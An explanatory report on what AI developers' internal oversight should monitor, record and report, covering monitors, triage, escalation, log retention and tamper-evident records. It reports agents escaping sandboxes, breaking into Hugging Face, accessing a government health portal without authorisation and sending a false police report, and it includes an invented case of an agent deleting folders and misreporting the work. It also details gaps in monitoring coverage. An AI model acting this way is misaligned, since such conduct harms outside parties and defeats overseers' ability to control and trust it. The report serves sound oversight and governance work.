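# What AI developers' internal oversight should monitor, record and report to decision-makers

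## How information about AI systems moves inside a developer

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software that writes code. Internal oversight tracks what the company's models and staff are doing and lets the company intervene. It depends on an oversight infrastructure, which consists of the systems, records and procedures the developer uses to learn of events and respond to them. Any large firm has some of this infrastructure, such as a list of who opened which file, but some of it is new because developers now also have to monitor programs that work for hours with no one operating them.

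Much of this activity takes place before the public sees a model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to its developer. They expected companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first. Researchers do an AI company's scarcest and most valuable work, so a company that automates some of it can pull further ahead of its rivals. Stix and colleagues also thought that a growing number of systems would likely never be deployed externally.

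Outsiders learn little about how a developer uses its AI systems internally. A public product generates user reports, press coverage and independent research, whatever the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use generates none of these. The developer's own records are therefore close to the only evidence of what happened. Whether those records are adequate became an urgent question in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal tests. The Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI reported in *OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour for those tests.

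### What runs inside

A training run adjusts the numbers that make up a model until its output improves. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most for oversight, the model attempts tasks, a scoring program grades the attempts, and the training software reinforces whatever led to good grades. Many of these tasks require an agent, which is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code repository. A large training run therefore contains a huge number of small episodes in which a model acts on a computer. Developers try to confine these episodes to a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to everything outside it.

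Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. From the outside they often look like training, with agents working in sandboxes, but the model does not learn from the results. OpenAI counts training experiments, evaluations and data-processing jobs as research workloads. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that each workload involving agents must have an approved safety case (a reasoned argument that the job is safe enough to run) and gets its own identification number. Without such an identifier, a person who finds an alarming line of text cannot tell which job produced it or which job to stop.

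In everyday work, an engineer asks a coding agent to find a bug, and the agent reads files, runs commands and proposes a change. Kwon and Casper describe access that an internal system can have but an outside customer's chatbot cannot: the company's private code, write access to experimental code, the ability to launch training runs, and connections to other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions may also rewrite the agent's standing instructions. Some internal models are "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, because researchers get more use out of a model that does not refuse.

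A model can have wider access in everyday internal use than in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, treats research and internal deployment as separate stages. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the difference in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI keeps the training environments of its frontier models off the live internet, but staff may give a model in internal deployment access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At that stage OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's own training and real-time monitoring.

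Some tests also involve outside partners. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work with OpenAI's internal models and systems. Depending on the test, they can see saved versions of a model, source code, training data and the monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo can also see flagged behaviour and records of past interventions. Such arrangements let more people read the developer's records. They can also scatter those records, since a partner that runs a test on its own computers holds part of the evidence.

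### One event, from occurrence to response

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run was trying to work out who wrote a blog post from a few clues and fragments of text. Its environment was supposed to have no route to the internet, but the agent found one and contacted a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report based on OpenAI's account, gives enough times to follow the event step by step.

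Developers first record information about an AI system in transcripts and logs. A transcript covers an agent's session, meaning its work on one task from start to finish. It contains the instructions, the tool calls and their results, and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before or between actions. Logs come from other systems and are time-stamped records of events such as network traffic, file access and permission changes. Transcripts are more useful for working out what an agent was attempting, and logs for establishing what data actually left the company's systems. The company's retention rules determine how long both are kept.

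A stored transcript is useful for oversight only when someone or something examines it. A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads transcripts or logs and flags what may need attention. Coverage is the share of relevant activity that a monitor examines. In the September case, the monitor flagged the session about 15 minutes after the agent had reached the outside service. It sent an alert, a message that tells a named person or team about a flagged case, and a human reviewer began work three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports the same two figures and adds that the run was still under way, so the team had a chance to intervene.

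The next step is triage, which means sorting flagged cases by severity to decide which to pass on and how quickly. When OpenAI searched more widely, it found other sessions in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route. The monitoring system had not given all of them the severity rating the company expected. Some assessments had classed the attempt as a failure because the agent did not get the information it was seeking, even though its requests had gone out. For a security team, the requests themselves were the incident, and it hardly matters whether the chatbot's answer was useful to the agent.

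Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority to decide on it. The decision-maker is the person or body at the end of that path, who can stop, restrict or approve the activity. In September, escalation was the slow part. Mediafax reports that OpenAI halted the run only after about two and a half hours. Whichever starting point is used, more than two hours passed after a person had started looking. OpenAI revised its procedures for intervening. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models afterwards, for 11 days according to IT之家.

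In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to the model. According to Raj, the job's output ends at most 35 seconds after the instruction to stop. This improves how a decision to stop is carried out, but doesn't reduce the time a person needs to understand an alert and decide what to do. The service also accepts stop requests from the monitoring systems, so OpenAI can stop some jobs without a human decision, though this will sometimes stop a harmless one.

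### Where the chain breaks

A company can be very good at collecting information and storing it where an investigator could find it, but poor at getting the relevant parts to a particular person with the power to do something, in time for them to act. It can hold a complete transcript of a dangerous session for months while every manager believes that nothing has gone wrong.

The path from event to response can fail in four ways:

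1. Nothing is on record.
2. A record exists, but nobody examines it.
3. A monitor or a person examines it, but the finding goes no further.
4. The finding reaches a decision-maker, who does not act.

Missing records are hard to notice because they leave nothing to count. An engineer may start an agent from their own script that does not report to the central system, or may see something odd and mention it only over lunch. Near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not, are especially easy to lose this way because no damage prompts anyone to ask questions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent whose commands kept hanging. The agent issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out and did not run. OpenAI knows about this because it was recording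 and reviewing the session.

Records that nobody examines are common, partly for the good reason that review costs money. Diario TI (2026), in a comparison of three developers, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic. This portion included traffic from a set of cybersecurity tests that were later found to contain incidents. At that sampling rate, a single bad session has a 1 in 500 chance of being reviewed. The comparison also reports that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which the company discovered ten weeks later, on 28 September. It is unclear whether a monitor had skipped that session or had read it and failed to recognise the problem.

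The third failure covers several faults. The monitor may classify a serious session as harmless. Triage may rank it too low, as happened with some of the sessions that OpenAI found after 20 September. Or the finding may sit in a queue. Diario TI reports that, as of late October, OpenAI's alerts to human responders outside frontier training worked only during office hours, and alerts for internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, were switched off. Agents also run outside office hours, so a session that goes wrong on a Friday evening could continue all weekend before anyone reads the alert.

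The evidence for the fourth failure comes from a *New York Times* report. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails in which two OpenAI employees told top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw the messages, but they rely on the employees, who spoke anonymously, for the claim that no additional security measures followed. If the employees are right, better monitors or faster alerts would have made no difference, because the warning had already reached people who could act on it.

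A decision-maker may consider a warning and reasonably decide not to act on it. Unless someone records that decision and the reasons for it, outsiders cannot distinguish it from neglect. The record should therefore include the response as well as the alert.

OpenAI's account of its long-running model describes a case in which monitoring led to action, as oversight is meant to. The company had given a limited group of staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and it was monitoring the sessions. In one session, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it spent about an hour getting around the restrictions of its sandbox and then published the results on a public code site. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that could pause a session and alert the user, and then restored limited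 access. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since, though this is the company's own account.

That episode also changed what OpenAI's monitor examines. Checks on single actions had let through sequences in which every step looked acceptable but nobody would have approved the outcome. The new monitor examines whole sessions. It therefore makes sense to count sessions rather than individual commands when estimating how much a monitoring system catches.

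### A worked example

Writing on behalf of the developer Google DeepMind, Shah and Flynn proposed three measures of monitoring in *Securing the future of AI agents* (June 2026): coverage (the fraction of traffic monitored), recall (the fraction of misaligned behaviour caught, called detection below) and time-to-response. The example below shows how such measures combine. **All its figures are invented.**

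Suppose a developer's agents complete 1,000,000 sessions a month, and 100 of these are serious enough that a decision-maker should hear about them. Every session leaves a transcript, and monitors examine 90% of the sessions. They flag 80% of the serious sessions they examine. Triage ranks 90% of the flagged serious sessions as serious, and half of those reach a decision-maker in time to make a difference.

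| Step | Invented rate | Serious cases remaining | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious sessions in the month | | 100 | |
| A monitor examines the session | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 72 | 18 |
| Triage ranks it as serious | 90% | 64.8 | 7.2 |
| It reaches a decision-maker in time | 50% | 32.4 | 32.4 |

About 32 of the 100 serious cases arrive in time (100 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 32.4), even though three of the four rates are 80% or higher.

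Suppose the developer has the money to improve one thing. Extending monitoring to every session raises the result from 32 to 36. A monitor that flags every serious session it examines would raise it to about 40. Getting 90% of the correctly ranked cases to a decision-maker in time would raise it to about 58. This last gain is much larger because half of the correctly ranked cases had been arriving too late. A company that publishes only its coverage figure can therefore report steady progress while most serious cases still reach decision-makers too late or never.

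The multiplication treats each rate as conditional on the step before. The 80% is a share of the serious sessions that a monitor examined, and the 90% for triage is a share of the serious sessions that the monitor flagged. Simply multiplying four rates measured on four different sets of sessions would therefore not be valid.

Coverage is the most likely point of failure in practice. The example assumes that monitors examine 90% of the serious sessions because they examine 90% of all sessions, which holds only if the serious ones are spread evenly. They may well not be, because the unmonitored tenth could consist of unusual experiments and special set-ups, where trouble is more likely. If half of the serious cases were in that tenth, monitors would examine only 50 of them and the final figure would fall from 32 to 18, even though official coverage would still be 90%. Anthropic's lightly sampled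 cybersecurity tests are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

How soon an alert must arrive depends on the harm. An alert the next morning is soon enough to fix a badly edited file but too late to stop a break-in that takes an hour. Shah and Flynn accept delayed review, followed by quick repair, for low-risk, reversible actions. For the most dangerous actions, such as a major cyberattack, they want the system to block the action before it happens.

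The example also assumes that every session has a transcript, and it stops when the case reaches the decision-maker. Because records may be missing and decision-makers may not act, 32 is an upper limit on the number of cases that get a proper response.

The example has so far ignored the 999,900 harmless sessions, of which monitors examine 90%, or about 899,910. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of those, it will produce about 900 false alerts a month alongside 72 true ones, so only about one alert in 13 or 14 will be genuine. Most alerts are false despite this low error rate because harmless sessions far outnumber serious ones. If the false alarm rate were 1%, there would be about 9,000 false alerts for the same 72 true ones.

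Someone has to check these alerts, and if each takes 20 minutes, 972 of them take 324 hours, or roughly a full month's work for two people. The rates also affect one another. Full coverage would add 8 true alerts and about 100 false ones, and if the same two people had to read them all, delivery might slow down enough to cancel the benefit.

Real alerts are harder to sort into true and false. Google DeepMind had a prototype monitor review a million coding-agent tasks, and Shah and Flynn report that most of the flagged events occurred because an agent misread its task or was too eager to complete it, with no adversarial intent. A team looking for sabotage would count some of those events as false alarms. But an overeager agent can still delete the wrong data, so a developer has to decide which of these cases its staff should see before it can measure its false-alarm rate.

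### Why a developer should store more than it passes on

The first problem with sending everything to everyone with authority, so that fewer cases get lost on the way, is the number of alerts. An executive who receives 972 alerts a month, 900 of them groundless, will soon stop opening them and miss the 72 real ones, which turns the third failure into the fourth.

Developers therefore filter in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes stages that run from lightweight automatic screening through more thorough automated investigation to a human response. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI systems triage almost all of OpenAI's security alerts more generally before a human analyst sees any, while people keep the high-impact decisions. Developers probably can't handle the volume any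 other way, but this means that a program decides which cases a person will ever consider, so someone should review a sample of the cases it dismissed.

Confidentiality is the second objection. A transcript can contain unreleased research, source code, passwords or a description of an unpatched security hole, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend sharing critical information about internal systems with selected recipients, including cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Frenkel and colleagues report a real case of exposure, in which independent security researchers found bugs that allowed them to view internal communications of OpenAI's employees.

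A coding agent's transcripts also record an employee's working day, including half-formed questions and mistakes. If the agent can read Slack, the transcripts may include messages from colleagues who never used it. Managers who received all of this would have a system for surveilling staff, whatever its original purpose. Employees who expected the transcripts to be used against them might move their work to tools that leave no central record, and the developer would then know less than before.

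These objections all apply less strongly to storage. A transcript in a restricted archive doesn't take up executives' time, and few people need to be able to open it. It often becomes useful only later, when someone knows what to look for. Mediafax reports that on 11 August 2026, while reviewing its models' past activity, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June, 54 days earlier. If OpenAI had kept records for only 30 days, the evidence might have been gone.

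Developers can also use old records to test their fixes. Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The reruns did not reproduce each episode exactly, since a model may act differently the second time, but without the stored sessions OpenAI would have had to invent its test cases.

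An archive of this kind is a target for intruders, and it holds a lot of information about the company's employees. Storing a wide range of records is therefore justified only if the developer tightly controls who can open the archive, logs each access, and keeps the records long enough for a slow investigation. A report to a decision-maker can be much shorter. It can state what happened, how sure the reviewers are, what is still running, and what needs deciding now, with a reference to the full transcript for anyone who has to check.

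## Proposals for what a developer should record about its own use of AI

A developer has to decide in advance what to record about its own use of AI, because it can't record a session that has already ended. Three 2025 publications approach this decision differently. Stix and colleagues begin with who may use an internal model and who grants access. Adler (2025), in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, proposes logging all internal use. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, consider which records an investigator would need after an accident.

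### Who may use a model

Stix and colleagues propose that each developer write three documents. A frontier safety policy sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Many leading developers already have one for public releases, and the proposal would extend it to internal use. An internal usage policy states which employees may use a given model, for what purpose and under what conditions. An oversight framework explains how the company enforces the other two and what information its overseers can demand.

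They also propose two bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The team, made up of technical and governance staff, tests each new model and puts safeguards in place before colleagues can use it. It then writes the board a report on the tests and safeguards, and a system card describing the model's capabilities and the safety work done on it. The board can ask for more tests or consult outside experts. If it approves the model, it writes the usage policy and informs the team, which only then opens access. The team keeps testing the model and reporting to the board, since developers may keep updating an internal model for a long time.

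Under the access policy, a person's access to a model depends on whether they need it for their work and possibly on a security clearance. Security researchers might get full access, while product and sales staff get limited access or none. The policy also covers AI systems that use other AI systems. As models become more capable, fewer users should have access. Technical limits support the policy, including access tokens that expire, caps on the number of requests, and perhaps a ceiling on how much critical code a model may write on its own. Enforcing that ceiling requires a record of which code came from a model.

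The board's tools would include usage dashboards, alerts about unusual access and automatic lockouts. Stix and colleagues suggest that the board could review usage daily and audit permissions regularly, especially after near misses. A board of independent outsiders is unlikely to do this every day, so the team that chose and installed the safeguards would probably prepare the reviews and write most of what the board reads about those safeguards. The board's right to inspect the dashboards and logs itself, or to send in an outside expert, may therefore matter more than the routine reports.

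Much of the scheme comes from other dangerous industries, where US regulation begins long before a product goes on sale. A laboratory that wants to possess certain pathogens must register with the health department, submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and undergo a security assessment by the Attorney General. A manufacturer that researches a new chemical in small quantities must assess the health risks and warn everyone who may come into contact with it, including employees. To test-market the chemical, the manufacturer must satisfy the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum quantity and number of people exposed. New pesticides, test reactors and experimental aircraft also need an experimental permit before testing, though Stix and colleagues give the reactors and aircraft less weight because their accidents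 tend to stay local.

These cases support the idea that internal use can require approval. The comparison is weaker for quantities, because an inspector can weigh a chemical, but a limit on the use of a model means little unless the developer logs every use. Also, a government agency issues the permits, whereas the company would, at least at first, appoint the experts on the overseeing board. Stix and colleagues suggest that the board could consist of officials once models raise national security concerns. They concede that an outside board can fail if others can overrule or disband it, and they cite OpenAI's previous board, which dismissed the chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days.

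The board would also decide who else learns about a model. Employees with access would receive the system card and the usage policy, because they may not otherwise know what the model can do. Selected government agencies would receive much more, including test results where national security is at stake. The public would receive little more than an outline of the safety procedures, partly because details of a company's progress could spur rivals to race.

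An obvious objection to these disclosures is that they could expose trade secrets. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) accept that this is a valid concern. The share of computing power that a company devotes to its internal models could reveal its strategy, and an account of how staff use them could help a competitor copy the work. They propose varying the detail, the timing and the audience. The public would get summaries, some facts would come out after a short delay, and sensitive figures would go to regulators or to third parties who have signed confidentiality agreements. This seems workable for most of what they want disclosed, but they admit that it does less to prevent embarrassment. A regulator who learns that a model works for days with hardly any supervision may well be alarmed, even if the company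 shares this confidentially.

A developer can answer several questions on their list only if it has already been keeping the relevant records. They ask what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, how long models typically work without human steering, and roughly how many employees have access. To answer the first question, the developer must have recorded whether an expert reviewed each change.

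Charnock and colleagues also widen the scope by defining internal deployment according to what a model does. They count any model that does AI research, generates training data or maintains the company's core systems, whether or not customers can buy it. Stix and colleagues count a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it, which would exclude a model on public sale even while it wrote the code that trains its successor. Charnock and colleagues' definition is clearly better for oversight, because the harm a model can do inside a company depends on its access there.

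Stix and colleagues also propose an anonymous whistleblowing platform, run by an independent third party, for cases that the rest of the system misses. Its reports would go to the board and, where necessary, to government agencies. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a worry among executives that staff could release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. A channel to a board with a duty of confidentiality would partly address that worry, because employees with serious concerns would have somewhere to take them other than the press.

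Stix and colleagues are much less specific about the records themselves. They want audit logs and rigorous bookkeeping but don't say what an entry should contain. Their measures also rely on tripwires, so a company has to act only once a model crosses some threshold, usually in a test. If the tests underestimate a model, the stricter oversight never starts.

### A log of all internal use

Adler's proposal doesn't depend on a test result. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, published his post on 4 April 2025 after reviewing what developers had made public about monitoring their own use of AI. He concluded that most of that use probably went unmonitored. This concerned him because models were writing security-critical code and analysing the results of safety tests, so a misbehaving model could weaken the defences meant to contain it. Stix and colleagues cite him on the lack of monitoring.

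Adler contrasts AI companies with carmakers, which can drive a faulty prototype around their own grounds without endangering pedestrians elsewhere. He thinks AI companies are more like laboratories that test new pathogens. A reader objected that a test flight would be a better comparison, since a plane can damage its surroundings. Adler replied that he also wanted to convey that a breach of containment might be impossible to repair.

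At a minimum, he wants companies to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of trouble such as scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), and follow up on anything worrying. He thinks a stronger version will probably become necessary soon, in which a control system covers every internal use and can intervene in real time in the most urgent cases.

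A developer has good practical reasons to begin with the weaker version, analysis after the event. It doesn't slow anyone down, and a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt a harmless job. The developer can repeat the analysis whenever it gets a better monitor or learns of a new kind of problem. It will need the log anyway if it later adds real-time control, because somebody has to check whether the interventions were right.

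But reviewing an action afterwards can't stop it. By the time a reviewer opens the transcript, the agent may have permanently deleted a file or sent confidential data to someone else's server. Some harm also grows before the review. If an agent introduces a security flaw into shared code on Monday and a reviewer finds it on Friday, colleagues have built four days of work on it, and other agents may have copied it. A flaw in training data may have gone into a new model by then. Later review can still limit the damage and find similar cases.

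Developers have since adopted much of this idea. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says frontier AI companies now do this kind of after-the-fact review, or "offline monitoring".

The main burden of these proposals is the time people would need to read transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) infers from Anthropic's reports that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of them. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If the average transcript took up one megabyte, which is only a guess, storing them all would take 50 to 100 terabytes a week, a modest amount for a company with access to large data centres. At 20 minutes each, reading every flagged transcript would occupy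 more than 800 people full time, while reading 50 takes about 17 hours.

So people see at most about one transcript in a million. For OpenAI, the same paper infers that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 internal coding sessions were escalated for review. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a hazard analysis of a generic developer, only tens of cases a week likewise reach people. A low rate of human review is not in itself a failure if the automated stages work and people regularly sample what those stages dismiss.

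A thorough investigation costs far more per case. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days on site instead of the planned two when they reviewed the records of the Hugging Face attack. The records included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and running the AI models that helped analyse them cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. A developer can pay that after a major incident, but hardly for every flagged session.

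Logging everything also makes staff surveillance a more serious problem. Adler says companies should monitor internal use even if they fully trust their employees, which fits a proposal aimed at the behaviour of models, but the same data would serve other purposes. A speaker in *the commercial case for monitoring every trajectory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines software that would tell employees as soon as they drifted from the company's strategy, and would check whether executives spent their time as their own strategy required. The post presents this as an attraction, but it could easily drive employees to tools that leave no record.

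A developer that wants complete logs therefore has its own reason to rule out such uses. Its internal usage policy could permit searches for model misbehaviour, security breaches and the causes of incidents, and forbid managers to use transcripts in performance reviews. Staff would have more reason to trust that the rule was being followed if the archive logged every search and someone outside their chain of command checked the search logs.

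### What an investigator needs

Adler says to log all use, but that could mean recording anything from a line in a billing system to every word the model produced. Ezell and colleagues are more exact. They write mainly about agents that companies offer to the public, but their reasoning carries over easily to internal ones. They define an incident as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm, and they sort the possible causes into three groups.

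System factors come from how the developer built the agent and stay the same from one session to the next. They include the training data, the feedback and learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes information between the model and its tools. Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handles the task. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a sound choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues stress that they use these terms to classify observable faults and don't assume that agents think as people do.

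One incident can have causes in all three groups, and each cause suggests a different repair. The main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. But outsiders can't tell from the public advisories whether the assistant failed to distinguish the commands hidden in the email from the user's requests, or recognised them and complied anyway, so they have little basis for judging whether the repair was adequate.

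A hypothetical incident shows what each record is for. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to clear old files from a shared drive because a training run needs the space. The agent deletes 40 folders and reports that it has removed temporary files. One of the folders held the only copy of the results of a safety test, and six days later a colleague looks for them.

With full records, an investigator could establish that someone had edited the agent's standing instructions two days before the deletion, so that it no longer asked for confirmation before deleting files. The investigator could also see that an outdated wiki page listed the folder as temporary storage, and that the agent read a note inside the folder saying to keep it but took the wiki page to be more recent. The table follows the list of records that Ezell and colleagues recommend and shows what an investigator would miss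 without each one.

| Record | What it shows in the invented case | What the investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The agent no longer had to ask before deleting | The failure to ask looks like a fault in the model |
| The engineer's request | It mentioned "old files" and named no folder | The engineer may have asked for this folder by name, which would make it a human mistake |
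| Pages and files the agent read | The wiki page listed the folder as temporary | Once someone corrects the page, the agent's choice makes no sense |
| Scaffolding logs | The note reached the model in full | The software may have cut the note off on the way |
| The agent's reasoning | It judged the wiki page to be more recent than the note | Overlooking the note and overruling it look the same |
| The agent's commands and messages | It deleted 40 folders and gave a misleading summary | The drive's log contains only the engineer's account name, so the engineer seems to have done it |
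| Metadata (times, session numbers) | The instructions changed two days before the deletion | Nobody can match the session to the drive's log or put the events in order |
| Change logs | Who removed the confirmation step, and when | Nobody knows to check other sessions since the change |
| Model version, settings and access to the model | In reruns with the old instructions, the agent usually asks first | Any repair remains a guess |
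| Tool permissions and the state of the drive | The agent could delete whatever the engineer could, and the other 39 folders held nothing important | Nobody knows what else has gone |

Most of these records are relevant to only one group of causes. For example, Ezell and colleagues match the request and the wiki page to contextual factors, and the scaffolding and change logs to system factors. The agent's reasoning, its commands and messages, and the metadata are relevant to all three groups, so a developer that can't keep every record should give those up last.

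However, Ezell and colleagues point out that the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action, and that some kinds of training make it less informative. In the invented case, the sentence about the wiki page is good evidence of why the agent deleted the folder, but not proof. If the agent still deletes the folder in reruns after someone has corrected the wiki page, the explanation was probably wrong.

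Later publications have added to the list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that reasoning records include the plans an agent rejected and the influence of the information it retrieved. Such records could show an investigator whether the agent in the example had considered asking the engineer and dropped the idea. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the agent's memory, the origin of its outside data, and its level of autonomy, both as designed and in practice. These levels differed in the example, where the agent was designed to ask before deleting but did not. The paper also warns that the material an agent was working from may exist only briefly, so a company that starts collecting it after an incident may be too late.

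Tests need their own records. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) covers everything from the task and the scaffolding's configuration to the grading. For example, the records should show why a run ended, because a run that the agent ended because it thought it had finished is different evidence from one cut off by a time limit or a spending cap. Without the grader's records, reviewers may attribute a grading error to the model.

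Ezell and colleagues largely leave out the people involved. They draw on an aviation classification with four levels of causes, the highest being the organisation, but none of their own three groups covers that level. In the example, a person removed the confirmation step. Somebody may have approved that, perhaps after a complaint that the agent asked too many questions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal about insuring AI agents, urges insurers to push for incident reports that cover system, context and cognitive error. It also calls for investigators to examine the chain of organisational decisions, as aviation investigators do with maintenance schedules, training and failures of communication.

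An archive should hold approvals, changes of permission and the name of the person on whose authority each agent was acting. Without these records, an agent can be blamed for a human mistake. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) mentions a headline saying that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. It is just as possible for an employee to be blamed for a mistake an agent made through their account. A company that followed Stix and colleagues would already have much of this information, because somebody would have had to grant the access in writing.

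### How long to keep the records

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending that period if an investigation requires it. Developers could keep logs longer from the start where incidents are more likely or would do more harm, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 stored customers' data for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies.

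An extension helps only if someone suspects a problem before the default period ends. The intrusion into the Australian health portal and the false police report both came to light well after 30 days. The default period should therefore be based on how long problems take to come to light.

*The commercial case for monitoring every trajectory* gives another reason for keeping records for a long time. When researchers discover a new security flaw, a company may want to search all its old sessions to see whether it was affected.

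Retention rules for customer data are a poor guide to how long a developer should keep records of internal use. Short retention protects members of the public who may have told a chatbot about an illness or a divorce. There is less reason to quickly delete an engineer's session on the company's code, though there is strong reason to quickly delete any private messages the agent read along the way. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could keep commands, metadata and change logs for years but delete the full text of routine sessions after several months. It could keep sessions that touched training data, security code or the results of safety tests for as long as it uses any model that came out of them. Minimum retention periods set by law would still apply.

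### Who may read or change them

A complete archive is an attractive target. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses ways to limit the damage from a breach, including encrypting individual fields, limiting access to stated purposes and managing retention. An analyst tracing network traffic could then see the time, tool and destination of each request, but would need separate approval to read the session text.

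Replacing employees' names with code numbers gives limited protection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had pseudonymised or aggregated. Inside a company, identifying someone may not even require an attack, because if three people work on a project, their colleagues can usually tell from a transcript which of them wrote it. Code numbers still help protect against casual browsing, but they can't replace limits on who can open the archive.

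Investigators also have to trust that the records are unaltered. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents write their logs to a simple file that is less protected than an ordinary operating system's logs and that a malicious tool could overwrite. Accidents can also damage a log. If the agent in the invented case had kept its log on the shared drive, the log might have been in one of the 40 folders. The paper recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and using storage that accepts new entries but not changes to old ones.

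Hash chaining adds a way to detect changes. A hash function turns any text into a short string, or fingerprint, and the slightest change to the text produces a different one. In a chained log, each fingerprint is calculated from the new record and the previous fingerprint. Editing a record therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one, so a checker who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Someone who controls the whole archive could hide the edit by replacing all of those fingerprints. To prevent this, the developer can regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside party, whose copy won't match a rewritten chain. The fingerprint reveals nothing of practical use about the records' contents.

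This makes it harder to delete data that a developer has good reason to remove, such as personal data past its retention period. One common technique is to encrypt each record with its own key and calculate the fingerprints from the encrypted version. Destroying the key makes the record unreadable but leaves the chain intact. Sharing records with an auditor raises a similar problem, because the developer may need to black out passwords or research secrets first. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that adds a signed attestation to such redactions and lets the auditor check offline that the evidence is otherwise unaltered. The paper also argues that investigators should be able to replay a recorded run under controlled conditions, which ordinary logs rarely allow.

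A chain of fingerprints cannot detect a record that was false when the agent wrote it, or supply a record that nobody made. To catch false records, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes collecting the evidence twice. The agent writes its own account of the work, while three independent programs record its tool calls, terminal commands and changes to files. After the session, another program scores how well the two versions agree, without the agent's involvement. In the invented case, this program would have compared the agent's message about temporary files with an independent list of 40 deleted folders, one of which contained a note saying to keep it. A check that evening could have found the mismatch six days before anyone missed the results, when a backup might still have existed.

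## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that people and companies publish and download. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had stored transcripts of nearly everything the agents did, and its staff had investigated two alerts about similar activity in the two weeks before. But OpenAI did not connect its tests with the break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

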